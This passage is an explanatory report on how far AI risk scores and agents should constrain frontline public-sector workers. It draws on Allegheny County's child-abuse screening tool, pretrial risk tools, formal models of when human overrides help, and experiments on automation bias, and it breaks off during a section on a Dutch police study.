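# How much discretion deployed AI agents should leave to frontline human operators

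## Frontline discretion, risk scores and the ways a system can limit a worker

Many public agencies now show frontline staff the output of an AI system while they decide a case. A child-abuse call screener may see a risk score, a number expressing a statistical model's estimate of the chance of a later bad outcome. A pretrial officer may see a recommendation to release or detain a defendant, and a police officer may start from a report drafted by a language model. In this report, the operator is the worker who uses the system on a live case, and the deploying organisation is the agency or company that deploys it. AI developers often use "operator" for the deploying company instead. The deploying organisation sets the rules for what happens when the operator and the system disagree.

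Suppose a teacher calls the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a nine-year-old comes to school unwashed and has missed two weeks of lessons. The call screener learns that the family lost its flat last month and moved in with an aunt, and that the mother has already asked the school for help. She thinks the county should not investigate, because a visit would frighten the family and turn up little. Then she runs the county's risk model, which gives a score near the top of the scale. The model draws on years of records that she has had no time to read and that may contain something important, but they contain nothing about the flat, the aunt or the mother's request. The county could let the screener close the case on her own, require a supervisor's agreement first, or take the choice away from her.

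### Why frontline workers have discretion

Discretion is an operator's freedom to choose among the permitted decisions in a case. The standard account of why junior public servants have so much of it is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. He grouped together schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and legal services offices because the workers in them who meet the public also have wide latitude to decide who gets a benefit or a penalty.

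Part of the reason is that legislators and managers write rules in advance for types of case, and a type such as "neglect" covers everything from an empty fridge to a parent who drinks. The goals are also unclear. A child protection office has to keep children safe and keep the state out of families that can manage, and no statute sets how much of one to give up for the other. Time is also short. Lipsky contrasts these workers with a drill sergeant, who can make recruits march in step without knowing anything about them. A caseworker has to respond to each person as an individual, which conflicts with the need to get through the queue. Workers cope by inventing their own routines and shortcuts. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, a 2006 article that revisits the theory, treats this as Lipsky's main thesis. These routines are, in effect, the policy that clients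 experience.

That article also divides discretion into three forms, concerning rules, tasks and values. The division is useful because a system can limit one form without limiting the others. A call screener has discretion over rules when the law lets her investigate or close a report. She has discretion over tasks when she chooses which records to open and whom to call back, and over values when she judges what would be fair to the family. A computer that gathers the records for her changes her tasks but need not affect her authority to close the report.

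What discretion buys is fit. The screener can take account of the aunt, which no rule-writer foresaw. The price is inconsistency, and the Allegheny office before it had a risk model shows how that comes about. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe the old procedure. Screeners could look up a family's history in the county's linked databases, and the county expected them to, but it gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and could not check whether they had looked. Nor did they learn what later happened to the families, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died. Two screeners could treat the same report differently for years without either of them finding out who was right. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the model under contract to the county, so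 they are well placed to describe it and have an interest in how it comes out.)

Discretion also leaves room for bias. A screener can often tell a child's race from the caller's description or the database, and the same discretion that lets her give weight to an aunt lets her give weight to race. She may also have more reason to avoid lenient mistakes than harsh ones. In bail and lending, as McKay notes in *Who decides?* (2025), a mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision. A released defendant may fail to appear, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. Hotline work is partly similar. If a screener closes a report and the child later dies, the case can reach the newspapers, while an unnecessary investigation looks diligent.

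### How a risk score is made

In its simplest form, a risk score is a checklist with points. From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky used a twelve-question checklist, which McKay reproduces, for defendants awaiting trial. Judges saw the defendant's risk band but not the number of points. A new offence while another case was pending added seven points. The lack of a settled local address added two, earlier misdemeanour convictions two, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse two. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the "moderate risk" band. One earlier felony conviction added a fourteenth point and moved the defendant into "high risk".

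The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, replaces the short checklist with a statistical model fitted to past cases. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), the developers started from nearly 77,000 referrals (reports of suspected maltreatment) from 2010 to 2014. For each referral, they had about 800 items of data that were available when the screener made the decision, and they looked for the items that best predicted what happened to the child afterwards. Since late 2018, the model's weights have come from LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little.

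The data cover all the children, parents, other household members and alleged perpetrators named on the referral. They include earlier contact with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services, and information from the child's birth record. The model does not use race as a predictor. For each child in the home, it estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The software converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score.

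The outcome a risk score predicts matters more than how the score is calculated. The first version of the Allegheny tool ran two models, one for the chance that a child would be removed from home and one for the chance that somebody would report the family again after the county had closed a report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a methodology report, gives the example of a referral with two children. The older scored 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, the younger scored 7 and 11, and the screener saw the highest score, 15. That score came from the repeat-report model, which had a weaker link to serious abuse. A family might score high on it because a neighbour kept reporting them. The county dropped that model and kept the removal model.

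Removal is still a stand-in for harm, since a judge can order it in error and a child can come to harm at home without any judge hearing of it. Allegheny County's current web page about the tool describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The department's 2024 paper and the article by Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the outcome more exactly, as court-ordered removal. A screener who reads a score of 19 as a forecast of injury is therefore reading too much into it.

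### Where the score enters the decision

State staff first sort each report into one of two legal classes. If a report alleges abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, the county must investigate, whatever the score. Other reports mostly allege neglect and typically concern truancy, poor housing or a parent's drug use. The county may send these reports for investigation (screen them in) or close them without one (screen them out). These discretionary reports made up 79 per cent of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

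When a report is discretionary, the screener reads the allegations and the family's history, runs the tool, and recommends a decision to a supervisor, who reviews it. The investigator who takes over a screened-in case never sees the score. The county wanted the tool to help screeners miss fewer children in danger, spare families needless investigations, and decide more consistently. The intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day. Erin Dalton, the department's director, has argued that nobody should have to make thousands of such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information" (*Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a National Criminal Justice Association news digest).

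According to the county's 2024 account, a score of 18 to 20 triggers the high-risk protocol if at least one child in the household is under 16. The screener then sees a notice instead of the number, and the software sets the decision to screen in. A score of 1 to 12 triggers the low-risk protocol if every child is at least seven, and the software sets the decision to screen out. Both decisions are defaults that supervisors may change, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that they regularly do.

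The high-risk default is stricter than the low-risk one. Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that a supervisor must expressly approve closing a high-risk referral, while investigating a low-risk one requires no such approval. They also report that there was no low-risk protocol before 2018. From November 2018 it applied to scores below 10 where all the children were over 11, and in October 2019 the county widened it to the present limits. Neither their 2026 article nor the county's current web page records any change to the protocols since the 2024 paper.

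These thresholds determine how much discretion the screener has in the case of the nine-year-old, assuming there are no other children in the home. At a score of 12, the software would propose closing the report, which she already wants to do. At 17, she would see the score with no default and make her own recommendation as usual. At 18, the software would enter a decision by default, and she would need a supervisor's agreement to overturn it. The one-point difference between 17 and 18 on a twenty-point scale may reflect very little about the family, but it determines whether the score only informs her or also restricts her. Whoever chose 18 as the cut-off took a little of the screener's discretion.

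### A scale of authority

A system is usually called "human in the loop" if a person is involved anywhere in the decision, so the phrase does not distinguish between those three situations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), by the economist Alex Albright, makes a sharper distinction between predictions and recommendations. A prediction is a claim about what will probably happen, while a recommendation adds a view about what to do, and therefore about how much risk is acceptable.

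In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature passed a law recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The checklist stayed the same, and a defendant with 13 points was as risky as before, but the judge now had the legislature's advice on bail for that defendant. The judge had no such advice for a defendant with 14 points.

In McKay's account, Albright's spectrum runs from no algorithmic information to predictions, then recommendations, then rules that dictate the outcome. The Allegheny protocols fall between recommendations and rules, so the spectrum needs two more levels.

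| Level | What the operator faces | What it takes to decide otherwise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | The case and the records | Nothing, since there is no output to depart from | Allegheny neglect reports before August 2016 |
| Prediction only | A score or risk band | Nothing, since the system proposes no decision | Allegheny reports outside both protocols |
| Recommendation | A proposed decision | Choosing differently | Kentucky bail after June 2011, low and moderate bands |
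| Default | A decision already entered | Changing the entry | Allegheny low-risk protocol |
| Approval needed | A decision that only a superior can release | Persuading the superior | Allegheny high-risk protocol |
| Binding rule | A fixed decision | Not possible | Pennsylvania reports of abuse as the law defines it |

The system only informs the operator near the top of this table, and it constrains the operator more further down. The Pennsylvania rule on abuse reports involves no algorithm, and agencies limited their workers' discretion long before they had risk models. Constraining the operator also does not always remove discretion from the agency. Under the high-risk protocol, the screener loses some discretion but the supervisor keeps it.

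Agencies can also discourage workers from departing from a recommendation, without forbidding it, by requiring extra work. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes pretrial officers in Virginia, who turn a defendant's score and charge into a recommendation for the court. An officer who sees aggravating or mitigating circumstances may depart from the recommendation, but must give the court a written justification. The officer is formally as free as a Kentucky judge, but on a busy morning the extra paperwork may be enough to deter a departure.

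An override is an operator's decision that departs from the system's recommendation or default. A screener who sees a score of 17 and closes the case has therefore not overridden the system, because a prediction alone is not a recommendation. Riley uses "override" more broadly, to include officers who quietly change the answers that go into the score so that the recommendation changes. This also defeats the system, but an auditor cannot count these cases because the record shows no departure from the recommendation.

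### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The first is an error of commission. For example, a county's records might merge a mother with another woman of the same name who has a long arrest history. The screener notices that the birth dates do not match but sends the case for investigation anyway because the screen shows high risk. The second is an error of omission. For example, a caller might mention in passing that the baby has been losing weight, and the screener does not ask about it because the score is 4 and nothing on the display prompts her to.

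Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which an operator rejects a system's output even when she knows it is more accurate than her own judgment. A screener might accept that the tool predicts removals better than she does, but start ignoring it after it gives a low score to a child who later ends up in hospital, even though she missed more cases than it did over the same period.

Neither term applies to a screener just because she agrees or disagrees with a score. She shows no bias if the score she accepts is correct, and overriding a wrong score is what the county kept her there to do. Judging either choice requires knowing the right decision, which in child protection or bail is often hard to establish even years later.

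A risk score gives the operator one number to accept or reject. An AI agent, usually a language model with access to an agency's software, carries out a series of actions, such as searching the records, choosing which to summarise, drafting the report and sending the letter. The operator then faces many small decisions that the agent has already made, including some she can't see.

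## When theory says operators should be able to overrule the system

An agency that lets operators overrule a system gets both their corrections and their mistakes. Whether it should let them depends on how often their overrides are right and how much harm each kind of error does. The same reasoning applies to a single proposed decision and to each small decision an AI agent makes along the way, although the harm is harder to state for the small ones.

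### The break-even condition

Consider only the cases in which the operator overrides the system. Where the system was wrong, the override avoids an error, and where it was right, the override introduces one. If *q* is the share of overrides in which the system was wrong, overriding lowers the total cost of errors when

*q* × (cost of the error avoided) > (1 − *q*) × (cost of the error introduced).

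So *q* has to exceed the cost of the error introduced divided by the sum of the two costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that missing a child at risk does four times as much harm as a needless investigation. A screener who cancels an investigation the system proposed prevents 1 unit of harm if the system was wrong and causes 4 if it was right. If the system was wrong in 70 out of 100 such overrides, she prevents 70 units of harm and causes 120. She breaks even if it was wrong in 80. When she adds an investigation the system didn't propose, she prevents 4 units if the system was wrong and causes 1 if it was right, so these overrides reduce harm overall if the system was wrong in more than 20 out of 100.

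| Cost of missing a child at risk (needless investigation = 1) | How often the system must be wrong when the operator cancels an investigation | How often it must be wrong when the operator adds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 4 | more than 80% | more than 20% |
| 9 | more than 90% | more than 10% |

When one kind of error does more harm than the other, an agency therefore has a reason to set different rules for each kind of override. It might let operators add investigations freely but ask them to get a second opinion before cancelling one. Allegheny's two protocols work roughly this way.

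A screener can be less certain when adding an investigation than when cancelling one, but adding one can take more skill, because the difficulty also depends on how often the system is wrong. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as investigating needlessly, the system should propose an investigation whenever the chance of danger is above 20 per cent, so many of the investigations it proposes will be needless. Suppose 60 per cent are. A screener who cancelled at random would be right 60 per cent of the time. To be right 80 per cent of the time, she would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to cancel a needless investigation as a necessary one. Now suppose 5 per cent of the reports the system proposes to close involve a child in danger. For 20 per cent of the reports she reopens to involve danger, she would have to be nearly five times as likely to reopen a report that involves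 danger as one that does not.

The cost ratio is also a value judgment. Someone who has watched an investigation frighten a family may set the ratio close to 1, which mostly removes the argument for unequal rights. The share *q* is a matter of fact, but agencies rarely observe it, so researchers have had to look for natural experiments to estimate it.

### What makes an override good or bad

Overrides beat cancelling decisions at random only if something steers the operator towards the cases the system gets wrong. The best candidate is private information, meaning relevant facts missing from the system's data, such as the aunt and the lost flat in the hotline example.

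Such facts help only if they change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a human equals the expected loss from keeping the system's original action after learning what the human knows. Suppose the records put the chance of danger at 60 per cent, and the screener's news about the aunt lowers it to 35. If missing a dangerous case is four times as bad as investigating a safe one, the county should investigate whenever the chance is above 20 per cent. It should therefore still investigate, and the screener's knowledge has no value for this decision. If the two errors were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50 per cent and the same knowledge would reverse the decision.

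Shah and colleagues studied 500 chest X-rays, which five radiologists had read for five conditions, giving 25 pairs of reader and condition. On average the readings improved on an image model's predictions. But when the researchers weighted false alarms five times as heavily as misses, 18 of the 25 pairs contained no case in which the reading would have changed the best action. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, 97.4 per cent of readings had no value for the decision. An agency that sends the cases of sharpest disagreement to human review could therefore waste most of its reviewers' time. The calculation assumes that somebody combines the reading and the model's estimate correctly, which operators may not do.

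Context may also be worth less than it seems. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, compared a human evaluator, who chooses which facts to look up for each person, with an algorithm that uses one fixed list for everybody. The algorithm's list can be much longer, and in their theory the extra facts generally outweigh the benefit of choosing, unless whoever picks the evaluator knows precisely how the facts relate to one another. This is a good argument against letting a screener browse the database and trust her impression. It is a weaker argument against relying on the teacher's phone call, which supplied facts that no list in the county's system contains.

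An operator may also have aims beyond the outcome the system predicts. A child welfare screener may care whether the family will ever ask the school for help again, which a forecast of the child's removal from home leaves out. If the county judges her overrides by removals alone, some that served its purposes well will look like errors. This argument can excuse nearly any override, so it is useful only to an agency that has stated its other aims.

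Other influences make overrides worse. Noise, such as a screener's tiredness at the end of a shift, pulls *q* back towards the rate she would get by overriding at random. Bias can push it lower still, if she is quicker to cancel investigations of families who resemble her own, whatever the danger to the child. She may also weigh the evidence badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat a system's advice as independent of what they already know. A screener who has read about three earlier referrals and then sees a high score may count the referrals twice, since the score already reflects them. People can also give the system too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment underweighted AI predictions, mainly because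 they were overconfident in their own information.

### Predicted risk and the benefit of acting

An operator can be right to overrule a perfectly accurate prediction, because a forecast of harm is not enough to decide whether to intervene. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, define the benefit of intervening as Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with intervention minus the outcome without it. A risk prediction usually estimates only one of these outcomes.

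In one hypothetical family, the chance of serious harm is 60 per cent without a visit and 58 per cent with one. In another, a visit would lead to help with childcare and cut the chance from 30 per cent to 10. A risk score ranks the first family higher, although a visit would reduce the second family's risk by ten times as much. Allegheny's score has a further gap because it estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates, but not what happens if the county closes the report.

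Prediction is enough for some decisions. An employer can rely on a forecast of an applicant's ability, because hiring someone doesn't change how able they are. Prediction is not enough in child protection, because the purpose of a visit is to change what happens to the child.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add the operator's response to the recommendation. A recommendation has value only when it changes her decision, so it achieves nothing if she ignores it or would have made the same decision anyway. A designer therefore needs to know how much acting helps in the cases where her decision changes, which can differ from how much it helps on average.

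The researchers tested this in an online hiring game with 25 hypothetical applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm saw only a personality type. Either fact alone, used perfectly, gave the right answer 76 per cent of the time. Every engineer was a good hire, and participants knew this. For the most successful advice, the researchers assumed that people would ignore it for engineers and tuned it to the other roles. Participants with this advice did better than people alone or than the algorithm could have done alone. But unlike anyone running a hotline, the researchers knew exactly what each side could see and which applicants were good.

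### Recommendations that make departing costly

An operator may know better than the system and still follow its recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model how this happens in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, the operator and her agency agree on how bad each error is, except that an error is worse for her if she made it against the recommendation. If a child is hurt after she closes a report that the system had proposed to investigate, she can expect an inquiry, but if she had followed the system's recommendation, she could point to it to explain her decision.

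Suppose a needless investigation causes a loss N and a missed danger causes a loss M. Without a recommendation from the system, the operator should investigate when the chance of danger is above N/(N + M), which is 20 per cent when N is 1 and M is 4. If she faces a personal penalty P for missing a danger that the system had flagged, her cut-off falls to N/(N + M + P) when the system recommends investigating. If she also faces a penalty R for a needless investigation that the system had advised against, her cut-off rises to (N + R)/(N + M + R) when the system recommends closing the case.

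The penalties can also come from the operator's own aversion to losses. Prospect theory, a standard account of choice under risk, holds that people feel losses from a reference point more strongly than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this produces the same penalties if the recommendation is the reference point. For an operator who feels losses twice as strongly, P is 4 and R is 1. Her cut-off is then 11 per cent when the system proposes to investigate and 33 per cent when it proposes to close, while the agency would want 20 per cent either way. If, after weighing everything, she puts the chance of danger between 11 and 33 per cent, she will do whatever the system recommends.

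Larger penalties make operators follow recommendations more often, and the agency's losses rise because it stops benefiting from what the operators know. The agency can do better with no recommendation at all when the penalties are high and the system has much less information than the operator, because the operator then follows the recommendation despite knowing better.

Without switching the system off, the agency can have it make the over-followed recommendation less often. For example, if cautious advice frightens operators, the system can advise caution in fewer borderline cases. The agency can also have the system give a neutral response when its prediction is uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a well-designed scheme with a neutral option can do at least as well as the operator alone and the system alone, provided that neutrality carries no penalty. They also show that hiding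 a mid-range risk score can help, even though it removes information. Allegheny's design is partly neutral because it sets no default for scores between its two protocols, but a screener may still read a 17 as an instruction.

The pessimistic results depend on the operator and the agency agreeing about costs. If a screener cares too little about needless investigations, a penalty for adding investigations against advice may bring her decisions closer to what the agency wants. This is the model's best argument for constraining operators. The results also depend on the operator interpreting the recommendation correctly and knowing how it relates to her own information. An operator who mistakes it for a verdict could do worse than the model predicts.

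An operator is blamed for an override only if it was wrong, but a written justification, like the one Virginia's pretrial officers must give, takes time for every override. In an extension of the model that adds a fixed burden for each override, an operator may follow a recommendation that she knows is wrong. Under the assumptions above, if filling out the form is worse for her than a needless investigation is for the county, she will never close a report against the system's recommendation, even when she is certain that the child is safe.

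### A limited budget of overrides

So far we have considered each override separately, but in practice operators may have a limited number, because a supervisor will tolerate only so many or the better service has few places. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a limited supply that an operator uses up over time. In the paper's setting, homelessness services, a scarce place goes by default to the neediest household, and an override gives it to another household that would benefit more. The gain is the difference in benefit between the two households.

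The best policy is a threshold rule. The operator should override when today's gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose she has one override and two periods. The default is already best in half of all cases, and an override brings a mean gain of 10 in the other half. Saving the override gives her an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the second period, so she should use it now only if the gain is at least 5. If the gain is 4, she should leave the system's decision in place even though she knows it is inferior. The absence of an override therefore does not mean that she agrees with the system, which is one of several reasons why override rates are hard to interpret.

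With more periods and more overrides, the threshold for overriding depends on how many of each remain. It falls as the number of remaining overrides grows. In the last period, any gain justifies using an override, since it can't be saved for later.

The paper's main theorem is that how often the operator should override depends on the shape of the distribution of benefits, not its scale. If every benefit becomes a hundred times larger, so do the gains and the threshold, and she overrides just as often. Adding a fixed amount to every household's benefit also changes nothing, because the differences between households stay the same.

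The distribution of gains matters a great deal, even when the mean stays at 10. If every gain is exactly 10, the threshold is 5 and the operator uses her override at the first opportunity. If nine gains in ten are worth 2 and the tenth is worth 82, the mean is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but she passes over nine opportunities in ten while she waits for the large gain. A cap on overrides does little harm in this second case, provided that operators recognise the rare large gain when it arrives. Where gains are modest and common, the same cap mostly blocks useful corrections.

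Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers decided without an algorithm whether to place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers fitted a short decision tree to these placements, using 34 facts about each household, and treated the tree's predictions as the routine. Caseworkers departed from that routine in 21.3 per cent of cases.

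Caseworkers' departures from the tree's predictions tracked the availability of places. For each standard deviation increase in the previous week's exits from transitional housing (about four exits), the odds that a caseworker would send a household to shelter against the tree's prediction fell by 19 per cent. Exits from shelter raised those odds by 16 per cent. The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing also had larger estimated gains and lower vulnerability than random groups of households for which the tree had predicted shelter. This fits the idea that caseworkers use discretion to favour households that would benefit more over those in greater need.

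The evidence for a budget is weaker. The odds of a departure were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and departures were also more common in October, when the federal fiscal year starts. The model predicts such early use of the budget when very large gains are rare. Staffing could also explain the pattern, for example if difficult weekend cases wait until Monday. The researchers found no sign that caseworkers became more sensitive to the remaining places as the year went on. Some of the 21.3 per cent must also be the tree's mistakes, since a depth-limited tree can only approximate how caseworkers thought.

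The model assumes that the operator sees the true gain when the case arrives, that gains are independent from one period to the next, and that she wants to maximise total benefit. The last assumption matters most. The model excludes bad overrides by construction, since every override raises welfare. An agency that serves the neediest first on principle would regard many of these "gains" as queue-jumping. A rule that makes operators save their overrides is also hard to defend when the current case involves a child at risk.

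### Letting the system choose which cases to hand over

In the models above, the operator chooses when to step in. *Learning to defer*, a method that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives that choice to the system. A program trained on past cases decides some new cases itself and passes the rest to a human. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) stresses that the human has no part in the cases the system keeps.

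According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), if all errors are equally bad, the system should hand over a case when the human's chance of being right is higher than the system's confidence in its own best answer. If some errors are worse than others, the system has to compare expected losses, which can change the result. Suppose 15 of 100 similar reports involve a child in danger, and missing one of them is four times as bad as a needless investigation. The system would close all 100 reports and be right 85 times, with a loss of 15 × 4 = 60. Screeners would miss five of the dangerous reports and needlessly investigate 20 of the safe ones, so they would be right only 75 times, but with a loss of 5 × 4 + 20 = 40. A rule based on accuracy would keep these reports from the screeners, even though their loss would be a third lower.

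In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest, together with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from splitting the cases rather than from showing people the prediction. But researchers can look up the correct answers in fact-checking, which makes it easier to learn which cases people and the AI each handle well.

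A system that learns to defer uses its own data to decide which cases to hand to a person. It can learn that screeners do better than it does on truancy reports in general, but not that a particular mother has moved in with her sister, because nothing in the records sets her case apart. If the records make the system confident, it keeps the case, and the person who took the call can't change the decision. An override right lets the operator act on facts like the mother's move. Learning to defer therefore works best when recorded features of a case predict whether the operator will do better than the system, and worst when that depends on what the operator hears on the call.

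The training data are another difficulty. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes labelled cases, records of each expert's decision, and a setting that doesn't change. Its stated limits include missing labels, changes in expert behaviour and unavailable experts. A hotline is likely to have all three problems. When the county closes a report without investigating, it never learns what an investigation would have found, and screeners who receive only the hard cases may start to decide differently.

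A milder alternative leaves every decision with the operator and controls only what she sees. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Noti and Chen, 2023) describes an experiment in which people first estimated pretrial risk themselves. A learned policy then showed them the algorithm's score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than their estimate. People predicted better under this policy than when they always saw the score.

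### Authority and effort

All of these models take the operator's knowledge as given. But a screener has to ask about the aunt, and she may not bother if the answer can't change anything. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem. The operator can spend effort to find out which course of action she prefers. The AI finds the agency's preferred course in some share of cases, without effort. Whoever has formal authority follows their own answer if they have one, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion.

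An operator without authority affects the outcome only when the AI finds nothing, so she has less reason to look. Athey and colleagues warn that operators may "fall asleep at the wheel". A better AI gives the operator even less reason to look, whether or not she has authority, because her work matters in fewer cases.

In an example with invented numbers and a quadratic cost of effort, the AI finds an answer in 60 per cent of cases, and an operator working alone would find one in 50 per cent. The agency's preferred course is worth half as much to the operator as her own. She then finds an answer in 35 per cent of cases if she has authority and in 20 per cent if the AI has it. If her preferred course gives the agency 90 per cent of the best possible value, the agency gets 70.5 per cent of that value under her authority and 67.2 per cent under the AI's. If her preferences are further from the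 agency's, so that her course gives it only 70 per cent, the agency does better under the AI's authority, getting 65.6 per cent rather than 63.5 per cent. Authority should go to the operator when her aims are close to the agency's and her effort responds strongly to having it.

The model also implies that an agency might gain by using a less reliable AI than it could afford, or even one whose choices operators dislike, because either would push operators to work harder. A public agency could hardly justify this to the families concerned. The finding is more useful as a warning that improving the software may help less than its accuracy figures suggest.

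The fact-checking experiment supports part of the mechanism, since participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. But Athey and colleagues assume that operators make an effort to get the outcome they prefer, and that they know how good the AI is. A screener may keep asking careful questions out of professional duty after she loses authority, or may not ask them even when she has authority because other calls are waiting. If the model is right about most screeners, Allegheny's high-risk protocol gives them less reason to look for facts that would justify closing a referral, because they cannot close it on their own.

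## Experiments with test cases on whether operators defer too much

The models above make many assumptions about how operators respond to advice, for example that a screener follows a recommendation because she wants to avoid blame, or asks fewer questions once she can't close a report on her own. Experiments with test cases measure how people respond. Researchers write a case, show it to a few hundred people and vary something about the advice, such as whether there is any, who gave it or whether it is correct. Each person is assigned a version at random, so a clear difference between the groups' decisions must come from what the researchers varied.

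If people with advice decide differently from people without it, the advice influenced them, but that doesn't show they defer too much, because following good advice is sensible. To detect automation bias, an experiment has to include evidence in the case that the advice is wrong. To find out whether people defer to machines in particular, and not to anyone who sounds expert, it has to give some participants the same advice from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) point out in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that earlier experiments on risk scores in criminal justice had neither feature.

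### From cockpits to case files

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the late 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes contradicted the other instruments. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its prompts even when reliable instruments showed something else. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. The researchers attributed the aided group's errors to a belief that the machine's judgment was superior and a reluctance to check it.

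Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this literature in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Similarly, in a medical experiment by Lyell and colleagues, prescribing errors rose by 56.9 per cent when software wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024).

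Public agencies differ from cockpits in ways that could affect how much operators defer. Pilots work every day with automation that is nearly always right, and their instruments can show when it is wrong. A caseworker may have used a risk score for only a few months, and the evidence against it may be a mother's account on the phone.

### One decision, three groups of Dutch participants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a secondary school. Ordinary citizens sometimes make such decisions, since parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and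 others that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe.

Most believed the personnel officer. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score by letting the lowest-scoring teacher go. In the second and third studies, the researchers also varied whether that teacher's surname was typically Dutch or typically Moroccan. For this comparison they counted only participants of Dutch descent.

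| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not compared | not compared |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the studies found automation bias. The first two together rule out all but a small preference for the algorithm. If 10.5 per cent of people follow the consultants, the results are compatible with up to about 15 per cent following the algorithm. The civil servants in the third study followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants.

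It is harder to say whether participants relied on the scores too little, because the case has no correct answer. Someone who believed the 95 per cent figure could reasonably have let the lowest-scoring teacher go. But citizens rejected the consultants' scores about as often as the algorithm's, so this was not algorithm aversion. They seem to have trusted a written description more than a score.

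The surnames were a test of selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. In study 2, about 47 of 383 participants acted on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, compared with about 35 of 409 when the name was Dutch. This is weak evidence, because the counts are small and the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the scores. In that group, the share who acted on a low score rose from 6.2 per cent for a Dutch name to 12.9 per cent for a Moroccan one, while with the algorithm's scores it rose only from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent. The contrast between the two sources could also be due to chance, but study 2 still offers little direct support for the idea that people follow algorithms selectively.

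The pattern reversed among the civil servants. They answered shortly after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model had used nationality to select families for fraud checks. A third of them mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also consider that officials on a panel linked to the government may have given answers that would look good. The aversion to the algorithm seems connected to what officials had heard. Among the 498 who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance.

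Studies 2 and 3 had different participants and ran at different times, so we can't tell whether the civil servants' training or the news caused the difference in results. If it was the news, the effect may have faded since.

### Advice that fits what the operator already thinks

An AI system may confirm or contradict police officers' professional hunches as well as their stereotypes. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) studied hunches in an experiment with 124 Dutch officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police would normally favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers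 expect the suspects to head for the motorway in a fast car.

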